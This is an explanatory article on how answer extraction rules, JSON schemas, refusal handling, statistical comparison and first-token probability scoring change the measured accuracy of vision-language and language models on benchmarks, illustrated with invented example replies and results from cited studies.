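# How parsing rules, JSON schemas and missing answers affect measured accuracy and refusals in multimodal model evaluations

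## How does a model's reply become a score?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Researchers measure such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about images, each with a reference answer. They usually publish one accuracy figure per model, and leaderboards rank models by it. To produce that figure, a program has to find an answer in each reply, tidy it, and compare it with the reference. The program also needs a rule for replies in which it finds no answer.

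Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ. *AutoRubric* (2025), a paper on training VLMs to reason, cites two earlier papers that tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVerse and reported 47.9% and 46.2%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. It attributes such gaps mainly to different grading models and evaluation software, though this is a judgement rather than an experimental result. Gaps of this size matter because they can be larger than the difference between two models. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight VLMs on benchmarks of short questions about images, and the closest two models were 1.4, 0.3 and 0.5 points apart on three of the benchmarks. How much of a reported difference between models comes from the steps after the model has formed its answer?

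### From image to raw reply

In an invented example, a model is shown a bar chart of a café's sales in one week, in which the bar for tea is the tallest. The prompt asks which drink sold the most, lists the options (A. Coffee, B. Tea, C. Juice, D. Water) and ends with an instruction to reply with the option letter only. The reference answer is B. Prompts of this kind are common, and *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) used the same instruction for every model and benchmark it covered. The instruction is a format request, meaning that nothing enforces it.

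Software splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, word fragments or punctuation marks. A separate encoder turns the image into visual tokens, which the model processes along with the text. The model then estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For the café chart, it might give 0.70 to "B", 0.12 to "The" and 0.08 to "C", with the remaining 0.10 spread over many thousands of others. The decoding software adds one token to the text, either the most likely one (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities (sampling). This repeats, with new probabilities each time, until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a token limit set by the evaluator. The generated text is the raw reply.

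Some evaluators take the answer from the model's probabilities instead of its written text. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark of how VLMs learn from a few examples, can also rank the options by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a piece of text, as an alternative to its text rule. OpenCompass' *VLMEvalKit*, an open-source toolkit for testing VLMs, has every model write a reply. Its documentation warns that its scores may not match the published ones exactly, partly because some benchmarks use probabilities and partly because some models have their own prompt templates.

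### From raw reply to verdict

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of experiments on text-only models, describes scoring as a chain: prompt, generated text, extractor, normalised answer, score. The extractor is the rule or program that turns a reply into the answer to be scored. Normalisation then removes differences that should not affect the score. *See2Think* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, normalises case, spaces, punctuation, unit formatting and common number formats. Each item scores 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not, and accuracy is the average of these scores.

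When the extractor returns nothing usable, the item has a missing answer. The evaluator must either count it as wrong or leave it out of the average.

Many extractors use a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. For the café question, a simple one would be `\b[ABCD]\b`. `[ABCD]` matches any one of the four capitals and each `\b` matches the edge of a word, so the pattern finds the B in "(B)" or "Answer: B." but not the B in "Bar". The pattern ignores meaning, so it also matches the first word of "A bar chart". *FewMMBench* acknowledges that its patterns occasionally misread unexpected replies.

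Evaluators try to make the answer easier to find by asking the model to mark it. *WildTableBench* (2026), a test on photographed and other real-world tables, tells the model to put its result after the words "Final answer:". *Human-MME* (2025), a benchmark on images of people, has a template for each question type, such as "Answer:" and a letter for a single choice, or four coordinates for a box drawn on the image. If the main pattern still fails to find an answer, the evaluation can use a fallback. *Promptception* (2025), a study of prompt wording, passes the reply to a small language model, GPT-4o mini, which infers the option that the reply most likely indicates.

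When a reply is in JSON, a program doesn't have to search the text for the answer. JSON is a plain-text format for data, and a JSON object is a set of named fields between curly brackets. *See2Think* uses one for its LLM judge, the language model that decides whether a free-form answer is right. The judge must return an object with a field "correct", which a program can read directly as true or false, and a field "reason" with a short explanation.

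A JSON schema describes which objects are acceptable. Here is one with two fields for the café question:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": { "type": "string" },
    "answer": { "type": "string", "enum": ["A", "B", "C", "D"] }
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "reasoning" field takes any text. The "answer" field is an enum, which accepts only values from a fixed list, and this list has no value for "cannot tell". The object must contain both fields and no others. An evaluator who pastes this schema into the prompt is only requesting the format. With constrained decoding, the software blocks every token that would break the schema as the model writes.

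### Five replies to one question

Suppose that five models look at the café chart and reply as follows.

| Raw reply | What a careful reader would conclude |
|---|---|
| `B` | The model chose B, which is right. |
| `A glance at the bars shows that tea sold the most, so the answer is B.` | The model chose B, which is right, but ignored the format request. |
| `{"reasoning": "The bar for juice is the tallest.", "answer": "C"}` | The model chose C, which is wrong. |
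| `I'm sorry, but I can't help with this image.` | The model refused and gave no answer. |
| `To find the best seller, compare the four bars. Coffee reaches about 120 and tea about 1` | The reply stops before any answer. Nobody can tell which letter would have followed. |

The JSON reply fits the schema but misreads the chart, so a valid format does not show that the answer is right. The apology is an explicit refusal, meaning that the model says it will not or cannot answer. The last reply is truncated, meaning that the token limit cut it off. A program that searches for an option letter may well return nothing for both the refusal and the truncated reply, although a reader could tell them apart. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government bodies that test AI, therefore advises evaluators to read transcripts. Its guide, *Automated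 Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that formatting errors and subtle refusals may not show in aggregate figures.

### What each type of answer depends on

Scoring a multiple-choice reply depends mostly on extracting the letter the model chose, because comparing that letter with a single-character reference is trivial. One weakness of the format is that a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *C³PO* (2026), a multimodal benchmark, avoids multiple choice for this reason and because models can eliminate options or favour certain positions in the list.

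With yes/no answers, the averaging step can affect the score more than the reading step. In *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), a test specification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a model sees three video frames and must decide whether they show an emergency. The metric is a weighted cost. Under the specification's own settings (a false alarm is weighted 20 times as heavily as a miss, and 1% of cases are real events), the normalised cost is the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false-alarm rate. Misreading one "no" as "yes" could therefore raise the cost more than hundreds of misreadings in the other direction. The scoring procedure gets the output, compares it with the ground truth and computes the error rates, but it has no rule for a reply that is neither yes nor no.

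The scoring of numerical answers depends on normalisation and tolerance. Verma points out that the same correct result may appear as 18, as 18.0 or with a currency sign. The chart benchmark ChartQA accepts any value within 5% of the reference, so if the reference is 120, an answer of 115 is correct but 113 is not. Other tests don't divide answers into right and wrong. NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) requires three probabilities per image and scores them by their mean squared error, so a near miss adds little to the error. *QCalEval* (Cao and Zhang, 2026) applies tolerance to JSON replies. For one of its question types, a program checks each field of the object against that field's own margin.

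When a model reads short text from an image, its score depends mostly on how its reply is compared with the reference, because one correct answer can take many forms. Ye and colleagues describe a benchmark question that asked which airline a jet in a photograph belonged to. The model wrote "Air France", but the benchmark marked the answer wrong because the reference was "Airfrance". For a road sign, "STOP", "Stop sign" and "The sign says STOP" are all correct, but an exact match accepts only some of them. They argue that a leaderboard figure is the share of outputs that pass a particular comparison rule, not the share of questions the model got right. *C³PO* tries an exact match after light clean-up and sends answers that don't match to an LLM judge.

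When a model is asked for a grade, its reply needs to separate the grade from the rest of the text. In *CHECK-MAT* (2025), VLMs grade photographed handwritten solutions from a Russian school-leaving exam in mathematics, and each reply contains an analysis, a final score and a justification. The analysis almost certainly contains many other numbers, and a parsing rule that picked the wrong one would still return a plausible grade. The prompt therefore requires a structured format from which a program can extract the score.

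Many benchmarks mix these types. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines 3,443 items from 14 components. Option extraction scores 1,453 of them, while numerical matching, LLM judges and a subway-route checker score much of the rest. The best model's overall score, 0.2847, therefore combines results from quite different scoring methods.

### Comparing two scores

Accuracy on a finite set of questions is an estimate, and a confidence interval expresses how far chance could have moved it. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value about 95 times in 100 if researchers repeated the test with fresh questions. For an accuracy p on n items, a rough version is

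$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that scores 70% on 1,000 items has an interval of about 67.2% to 72.8%. Halving its width would take four times as many items. According to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, this kind of interval suits claims about the wider population of similar questions (generalised accuracy) but is too wide for claims about the benchmark's fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy).

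Even large benchmarks can fail to separate closely ranked models. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a published table of nine language models on MMLU, a text-only exam with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. The confidence intervals cover only sampling error, and Chandrahas notes that the analysis software cannot correct for inconsistent evaluation protocols.

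A paired comparison is sharper. It takes the same items under two conditions and looks at each item twice. McNemar's test, the standard tool for right-or-wrong outcomes, ignores every item that is right under both conditions or wrong under both, and counts only the discordant ones: b items that are right only under the first condition and c items that are right only under the second. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), a text-only study that compares two ways of scoring the same model, gives the statistic as

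$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If the two conditions were equally good, b and c would be about the same, and a value above 3.84 would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time.

In one of Verma's text-only experiments, the same model answered 512 maths problems with a limit of 256 tokens and again with 1,024. With the longer limit, 197 wrong answers became right and no right answer became wrong, so b is 0, c is 197 and the statistic is about 195. Accuracy rose by 197/512, or 38.5 percentage points. The formula for paired intervals in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a margin of about 4.2 points on either side. When Verma raised the limit again, from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on 1,319 problems, one answer changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right, so the statistic is zero.

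McNemar's test does not detect a changed answer if the verdict stays the same. In the 512-problem run, 221 final answers differed between the two limits, and 24 of those differences did not change the verdict. The test also does not detect when an extractor replaces one wrong answer with another.

The paired design also suits the steps after generation. An evaluator can store one set of replies and run two extractors over it. Because both extractors read the same replies, any item that is scored differently is due to the extractors alone.

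## How much can the extraction rule alone change the score?

Verma tested Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Applying three extraction rules to the same stored replies gave scores of 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%. The gap of 35.78 percentage points between the highest and lowest scores is nearly as large as the gain from a longer token limit in Verma's 512-problem run.

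### Three ways to find a number

| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Take the number after the marker `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Look for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, and otherwise take the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

An invented problem shows how the rules come apart. A customer buys three boxes at $4 each and has a $3 voucher, and the model replies:

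```text
Three boxes cost 3 × 4 = 12
With the voucher, the customer pays $9.
```

The last-number rule returns 9, which is correct. The marker rule returns nothing because the reply has no `####`. A rule that looks for an equals sign can stop at 12. If the model had added "The voucher saves $3", the last-number rule would have returned 3.

Verma's replies caused similar extraction problems. Some gave the final value away from the marker or continued after it, and the marker rule missed answers that the last-number rule recovered. The loose rule distorted the scores most because its patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic.

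The 33-item gap between the last-number and marker rules is a net figure, since each rule may have marked some items correct that the other marked wrong. By McNemar's test, the gap is significant unless the two rules scored more than 266 items differently. The 472-item gap between the last-number and loose rules is significant regardless of how many items they scored differently.

The parse rate (the share of replies in which the extractor finds an answer) would not have revealed the loose rule's errors. That rule falls back on the last number, so like the last-number rule, it returns an answer for every reply that contains a number. The two rules should have about the same parse rate, even though their accuracies differ by almost 36 points. Wrongly extracted answers look like the model's own mistakes, so they are harder to notice in the records than missing answers.

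The last-number rule suits maths solutions that end with their result, but Verma does not conclude that it is best in general. A reply about a chart may well end with some other number, as in "Tea sold 120 cups in week 32". The rule also returns a number from most truncated replies, whether or not the model had reached its answer. In another of Verma's runs with the same model, problems and 512-token limit, 3.0% of replies hit the limit.

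### An option-letter parser, step by step

For multiple-choice questions, the parser must extract a letter instead of a number. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2024) presented a large benchmark of questions from many academic subjects, with images ranging from plots to sheet music. Other projects now use different versions of MMMU-style scoring code. In February 2026 the MMMU team released the answers to its test set, so anyone can now score that set locally with any parser.

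One version is in InfoChartQA's *compare_multiple.py*, a scoring script for a chart benchmark. It works in this order:

1. It looks for each option letter in round brackets, such as "(B)".
2. If it finds none, it looks for each letter with a space on both sides.
3. If it still has nothing and the reply is longer than five words, it looks for the wording of each option, ignoring capitals.
4. If that fails too, it gives up. A comment in the code describes this step as a random choice, but the code returns the word "None" followed by a random number. No reference answer matches that, so the item counts as wrong.

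When a step finds several options, the script takes the one that occurs last in the reply.

VLMEvalKit's *cmmmu.py*, which scores a Chinese counterpart of MMMU, keeps the same order of steps but changes the details. Its second step counts a capital letter anywhere, even inside a word. The script chooses the option that occurs most often, and if nothing matches, it actually picks one at random. The looser second step may do little harm in Chinese text, where stray Latin capitals are rare, but it is riskier in English.

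The table below shows what each set of rules extracts from the five replies to the café question, where the right answer was B, tea. Both columns assume that earlier clean-up has removed the final full stop and put a space at each end of the reply.

| Raw reply | Last match (InfoChartQA) | Most frequent match (VLMEvalKit) |
|---|---|---|
| `B` | B, right | B, right |
| `A glance at the bars shows that tea sold the most, so the answer is B.` | B, right | A tie between A and B |
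| `{"reasoning": "The bar for juice is the tallest.", "answer": "C"}` | C, wrong | C, wrong |
| `I'm sorry, but I can't help with this image.` | No answer, wrong | A random option |
| `To find the best seller, compare the four bars. Coffee reaches about 120 and tea about 1` | B, right | C, wrong |

The truncated reply contains no answer, but the two parsers return different letters. The first finds "Coffee" and "tea" and chooses the later one, which is scored as correct. The second mistakes the capital C in "Coffee" for option C, which is juice. With the JSON reply, the first parser gets the model's answer partly by luck. It misses the letter C because the letter is between quotation marks rather than spaces, but it finds the word "juice" in the reasoning.

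Small changes in formatting can also affect the score. Many models put their answer in bold, which appears in raw text as `**B**`. If that is the whole reply, the last-match parser finds nothing, because the letter has an asterisk on each side and the reply is only one word long, so a correct answer is marked wrong. Brackets can also cause errors. In "The answer is B, not (A)", the parser finds "(A)" at the first step and never looks for the B.

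### When a refusal becomes an answer

Suppose a model answers a four-option question with "I cannot tell. A clearer image is needed." This is an abstention, an explicit refusal because the image does not hold enough information. Neither parser finds a letter in brackets, so at the second step both match the "A" that opens the second sentence and record option A instead of a refusal. The reply is scored as correct if A is the right answer, and otherwise as an error that looks like a misreading of the image.

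When a question has nine or more options, the pronoun "I" can also be mistaken for an answer. EvalScope's *mmmu pro* page documents a ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, a harder successor to MMMU, so its option letters include I. Given the reply "Sorry, I cannot tell from this image", the last-match parser would find "I" between two spaces and record option I. EvalScope's own prompt specifies a last line of the form "ANSWER: [LETTER]". An extractor that accepts only that line would not record this reply as option I.

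Parsers for open questions can also score replies wrongly. FlagEvalMM, an evaluation toolkit whose MMMU scorer builds on the official code, extracts the part of the reply after words such as "is", "so" or "answer", or keeps the whole reply if there are no such words. It then marks the item right if the reference text occurs anywhere in that text. If the reference is "no", the reply "I cannot tell" therefore counts as correct, because "cannot" contains "no".

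The same code collects every number in the part of the response it kept and marks the item correct if any of them matches the reference. A hedged answer such as "The difference is either 12 or 15" therefore gets full credit whether the reference is 12 or 15, whereas the option-letter parsers would have forced a choice.

One line of code can determine whether an unreadable reply is replaced with a guess. In the script *eval science qa*, a function converts the predicted letter into an option number, or returns −1, meaning no answer, if the letter is not on the list. Directly below is a leftover line that would pick an option at random, but it never runs. Without the −1 line, every unreadable reply would have a chance of being marked correct. The section on missing answers gives the number of points such guesses add.

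### First, last or most frequent?

Models often mention more than one answer, especially when the prompt asks them to reason, so the extractor needs a rule for choosing one. The invented replies below show which answer three common rules would choose, assuming each rule matches "yes" and "no" as whole words.

| Reply | What the model concluded | First match | Last match | Most frequent match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
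| `Yes. On closer look, no.` | No | Yes | No | Tie |
| `Yes, the shop looks open. Yes, the sign is lit. On closer look, no.` | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| `No. A yes would need a green light.` | No | No | Yes | Tie |
| `(B). The bars for (A), (C) and (D) are shorter.` | B | B | D | Four-way tie |

A first-match rule misreads models that correct themselves, while a last-match rule misreads models that answer first and explain afterwards. Counting matches helps when a model repeats its conclusion, but it favours whichever answer the model discussed most. It also produces ties, particularly in short replies, so it needs a tie-breaking rule.

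Taking the last match usually works better when the prompt asks for reasoning before the answer, and taking the first match when it asks for the answer before an explanation. Applying one rule to models that respond in different ways can distort the comparison between them. For example, a first-match rule will penalise a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, even if it reads a chart as well as a model that answers immediately.

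An answer marker removes much of the guesswork. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark for language models, looks first for "Final Answer:" followed by True, False or a whole number. If the marker is absent, it takes the last standalone value of the right type. This fallback recovers valid answers given without the marker, but it has the weaknesses of any last-match rule. For example, it would read "I cannot tell whether the statement is True or False" as False. *PetriBench* releases its raw replies and extracted answers, so outsiders can look for such cases.

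### Two extraction rules on image puzzles

The failures described so far come from text-only replies or from examples worked by hand. *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared two extraction rules on questions about images. It tested 27 models on 1,180 multiple-choice puzzles about rotating, folding and cutting shapes. Several open-weight models scored lower when the prompt asked them to reason before answering. Long replies are harder to parse than single letters, so the extractor was a plausible cause of the lower scores.

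Extract Rule A looks for a cue, such as an answer tag or the words "the answer is", and takes the option letter from the text between the cue and the next full stop. Extract Rule B does the same but accepts only a letter that stands alone. If it finds none, it tries a list of more specific patterns, such as a letter in a box or after the word "option".

The stricter letter test is useful in this benchmark because option D reads "All three other options are incorrect" in 310 of the questions. If a model writes out those words instead of the letter, Rule A can match the capital A in "All" and record the answer as option A.

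Wang and colleagues report how far accuracy fell with reasoning under each rule, in percentage points:

| Model | Drop under Rule A | Drop under Rule B | Change in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL-VL-1.5-2B | 8.22 | 7.29 | 0.93 smaller |
| DeepSeek-VL2-3B | 5.18 | 5.01 | 0.17 smaller |
| Kimi-VL-16B | 8.47 | 9.66 | 1.19 larger |

The last column gives the change in the drop, not in accuracy. On 1,180 questions, the three changes correspond to a net 11, 2 and 14 items. The labels on the first two rows are probably swapped, because the same paper's main results imply a drop of about 5.2 points for the SAIL model and 8.2 for the DeepSeek model.

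Wang and colleagues conclude that the drop is a failure of reasoning, not a parsing error. Most of the drop does remain after switching from one rule to the other. But the comparison can't detect errors that both rules make, and the rules share their first stage. If a model wrote "The correct answer must be larger than A. That leaves C", both would keep only the text up to the first full stop and return A.

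Another result in the paper suggests that some parsing problems may remain. When asked to reason, the Kimi model got only 6 of the 120 cube-counting puzzles right (5%), while random guessing scored 25%. A model that can't count cubes should still score about 25%. Kimi may often have written the number of cubes instead of the option letter. If it had scored 25% on those puzzles, its overall accuracy with reasoning would have been about 2 points higher, roughly a quarter of its drop under Rule A.

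Changing the rule moved the score by about 1 point here and by almost 36 points in Verma's experiment. The size of the change depends on how much the rules differ and on how the models write. Rules A and B are similar, and the replies mostly had to end in one of four letters, whereas Verma's rules searched for a number in quite different places.

### What better parsing recovered

*The IOL-AI Challenge*, by Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), gives some of the largest recent examples. They tested 15 models on text-only puzzles from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which school students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages. The scoring program compares each task's list of answers with the reference list position by position, so one extra line at the top can cause every later answer to be marked wrong.

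The researchers scored the models' output before and after a custom parser had cleaned it. The parser removed formatting marks and item labels, and repaired lists that a model had written as JSON on a single line. The score, from 0 to 100, is the geometric mean of exact matches and a measure of partial overlap between strings, so it is not plain accuracy. The format match rate is the share of tasks in which the output had the expected line format.

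| Model | Score before | Score after | Format match before | Format match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 | 92.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 | 92.9% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 71.4% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 41.0 | 64.3% | 92.9% |
| Command A+ | 16.5 | 19.4 | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol had identical format match rates, but parsing added 14.1 points to one and nothing to the other. Command A+ gained 2.9 points even though its format match rate was already 100%. The rate poorly predicts how many points a model loses because of the parser, since it doesn't count faults such as a label before an otherwise correct answer.

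The order of the models changed too. GLM-5.2 overtook DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Gemini 3.6 Flash overtook GPT-5.6 Sol for second place. Sánchez and colleagues sent the two highest-scoring models to the Olympiad's jury for human grading, so with the unparsed scores, GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone instead of Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The paper states that parsing never lowered a score, but its results show Gemma 4 31B falling from 23.3 to 23.2. A more serious worry is that researchers may write such repairs to suit outputs they have already seen. Sánchez and colleagues reduced that risk by developing their script on an older set of puzzles, although they describe some of their format fixes as post hoc.

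In a second text-only case, the parse rate changed much more, but the ranking hardly changed. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of existing benchmarks, and tests 15 open-weight models on it in English and Korean. The prompt asks for the final answer in `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX typesetting command. At first, the extractor failed on 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies and 13.33% of its English ones. The researchers then added patterns for common Korean phrasings, such as the equivalent of "the correct answer is B", and rescored all the replies. Gemma's failure rate fell to 1.14%.

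The paper's breakdown by extraction method gives a conflicting figure. It shows that 2.01% of Gemma's Korean replies had a boxed answer, the added rules recovered answers from another 54.60%, and 43.40% yielded no answer. Whichever figure is right, the first extractor missed an answer in more than half of the replies.

The rankings before and after had a Spearman correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. With 15 models, that is roughly the correlation if one model climbs two places and the others keep their relative order. This is reassuring for the ranking as a whole, but the model whose replies the extractor had been discarding could still have a very different score. The correlation uses only positions, so a low-ranked model can gain many points without affecting it much.

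The researchers also read 160 of the replies that still had no extracted answer and found a valid answer in only 2 of them. This check is useful and takes little work, but it only finds answers the extractor missed. To find wrongly extracted answers, they would also have had to read replies for which the extractor returned an answer.

### Is a format failure a wrong answer?

Some evaluators would object to recovering answers from misformatted responses, because a model that ignores the prompt's format instruction has failed part of the task. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts extraction failures as wrong, on the grounds that they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language under test. Gemma's results give this argument some support, since the model complied far less often in Korean even though the format request was the same in both languages.

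The re-scoring also showed that many of Gemma's Korean replies stated an answer in an ordinary Korean phrase. The missing box was the model's failure, but whether the answer counted depended on which phrases the researchers had included. Readers could have learned almost nothing about the model's knowledge in Korean from a low score under the first extractor.

Wang and colleagues instead left InternVL3-2B out of their test of direct answers because it kept writing out its reasoning when the prompt forbade it. They described this as a limitation in following instructions rather than in reasoning. Leaving the model out keeps format failures from distorting its accuracy, but the comparison then covers only models that comply, so it doesn't help a reader who wants to use InternVL3-2B.

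Verma sensibly recommends using one validated extractor to compare models, unless the study is meant to measure formatting itself. Counting an unboxed answer as a failure makes sense for someone building software that can only read a boxed letter, but not for someone testing whether a model can read a chart.

Even a test meant to measure format is fair only if the prompt states the required format and the extractor accepts every answer the prompt allows. The café prompt asked for the option letter only. A model that replies with a bold B has arguably done that, and a parser that rejects the asterisks is enforcing a rule the prompt never stated. GLM-5.2's 30.5 is a reasonable score for how well its raw output would serve a program that expects one answer per line, and its 45.0 is a better estimate of how well it solves the puzzles. Evaluations should report both scores so that readers can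 see the penalty and choose the score they need.

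## What does the probability of the first answer token measure?

An evaluator can bypass text-matching rules by reading the answer from the model's token probabilities. First-token scoring compares the probabilities of the possible answer tokens at the position where the answer should start. This takes one pass through the model and gives every item an answer, so the parse rate is always 100%. But the recorded answer may be one that the model would never have written.

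### From token probabilities to an answer

For a multiple-choice question, the software picks the option letter with the highest probability. In the café example, the model gave 0.70 to "B" and 0.08 to "C", so the recorded answer is B. For a yes/no question, the usual score is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{v \in Y} p(v)}{\sum_{v \in Y} p(v) + \sum_{v \in N} p(v)}$$

where p(v) is the probability of token v, Y is the set of tokens that spell "yes" and N is the set that spell "no". Each set has several members because a model's vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "yes", "Yes" and the same words with a space in front. If the "yes" tokens hold 0.54 of the probability and the "no" tokens 0.18, P(yes) is 0.54/0.72, or 0.75. An evaluator can turn this into a plain answer by cutting it at 0.5, or keep it as a graded score. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark on word meanings, uses it to rank images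 by how well they match the intended sense of a word.

The division discards the remaining 0.28 of the probability. If the "yes" tokens had a total probability of 0.0003 and the "no" tokens 0.0001, P(yes) would still be 0.75, even though the model would almost certainly start its answer with another word.

Of the five replies to the café question, only the bare `B` starts with the letter the model chose. The long correct reply starts with "A glance", so first-token scoring would record A. The other three start with a curly bracket, "I'm" and "To". For these, the software would record whichever letter had the most of the leftover probability, so it would count even the refusal as an answer.

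Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, named both failures in text-only models. Misalignment means that the most probable first token is not an option at all, and misinterpretation means that it is a valid letter used as an ordinary word. Misalignment was very common for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, where the most probable first token was an option letter on only 9.5% of questions. Picking the most probable of the four letters still gave 63.1% accuracy, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the letter probabilities held information about the right answer even when the most probable first token was not an option letter.

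An answer prefix can reduce misalignment. The evaluator writes the opening words of the reply, such as "my answer is:", and reads the probabilities for the next token. With a prefix, the share of valid first tokens rose to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy rose to 68.4%. But for Phi-4-14B, the share rose from 10.7% to only 41.2%.

### Which tokens to compare

Leaving out the spelling a model uses can badly distort its score. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. One version of first-token scoring compares the probabilities of only two tokens, lower-case "yes" and "no" without a leading space. The model never produced either token in 9,000 questions, because it always started with a capitalised word preceded by a space. On the hardest 3,000 questions, the model answered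 "No" 1,644 times, and the two-token comparison scored 924 of those answers as "yes".

POPE uses the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of objects present that the model finds. F1 was 0.7608 with the two tokens and 0.8221 with eight spellings. This 6.13-point difference on a 100-point scale is larger than the improvement that five of six surveyed papers reported for their new methods. None of the six papers states how it read the answers, so readers can't tell whether this choice affected the published gains.

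The same token number can refer to different tokens in different models. Jayakumar and Thilak applied LLaVA-1.5's token numbers to two models with different vocabularies. The two-token comparison gave an F1 of about 0.667, the score for answering "yes" every time, and the eight-token comparison gave zero. Looking up the tokens in each model's own vocabulary gave F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.92 on every model tested.

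Frontera Del Valle (2026) reports making a similar mistake in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*. SmolVLM-2B scored close to chance on questions about colours because the software looked for "green" while the model wrote "Green" with a space in front. For some models, numbered options can't be scored by their first token because every number starts with the same space token.

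The prompt also determines which tokens the software compares. In *RAMP*, Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026) asked three VLMs the same 500 POPE questions in two ways. In one, they compared "yes" with "no", and in the other, they listed "A. yes" and "B. no" and compared the letters.

| Model | Accuracy with yes/no | Accuracy with A/B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8% | 51.6% | −20.2 |
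| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4% | 66.0% | −16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2% | 87.0% | +1.8 |

In an earlier run, Zeng and colleagues had also swapped the options so that A meant "no". SmolVLM-256M's answer changed on 401 of the 500 questions, which means it kept choosing the same letter regardless of what the letter meant. Its 51.6% is therefore a poor measure of its visual ability. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answer changed on 7 of 487 questions.

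Accuracy can barely change even when many individual answers do. On 104 yes/no questions from ChartQA, 40 of SmolVLM-500M's answers became right with the letters and 39 became wrong. (The paper's results table implies a net gain of two items rather than one.) Two sets of random guesses would disagree on about half of the questions, so disagreement on about three quarters suggests that the two formats pushed the model towards opposite answers.

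### First tokens and written answers in 2024

First-token scoring made sense for early language models, which often continued a question with unusable text. Later models, trained to follow instructions, could write an answer, so researchers could check whether it matched the first-token choice.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the first-token choice with the written answer for six text-only chat models. They asked each question from MMLU and a set of 414 opinion-survey questions ten times, with the options in a different order each time. On the survey questions, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b, compared with 13.3% for the 70b version. The mismatch persisted even when the prompt included an instruction to start with a single letter.

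Refusals caused much of the disagreement between first-token and written answers. Llama2-7b refused up to 51.4% of the survey questions and every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. Its written answers therefore scored zero on that subject, but first-token scoring still recorded a letter for each question. First-token scoring cannot record a refusal when the only candidate tokens are A, B, C and D. Wang, Ma and colleagues included "Refused" as a candidate on the survey questions, but the mismatch was still large.

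An example in the prompt could also bias the first token. When the example ended with "Answer: C", Llama2-70b's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time. Its written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared accuracy on MMLU under the two methods:

| Model | First-token accuracy | Written-answer accuracy | Mismatch rate |
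|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama2-13b | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7b | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

Mistral-7b led Gemma-7b by 23 points under first-token scoring, but by less than 3 points when a classifier read the written answers. Gemma usually started its reply with "Answer:", so the software was reading the wrong position. Scoring Gemma's third token instead made its choices slightly more stable when the question was reworded or the options reordered, but its written answers were still more stable.

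### One model, four scoring paths

Verma found an even larger gap in a newer text-only model. Qwen3-14B answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions under four set-ups:

| Prompt | How the answer was read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format, no worked examples | From written text | 77.2% |
| Chat format, five worked examples | From written text | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five worked examples | From the probabilities of the options | 75.8% |
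| Chat format | From the letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1% |

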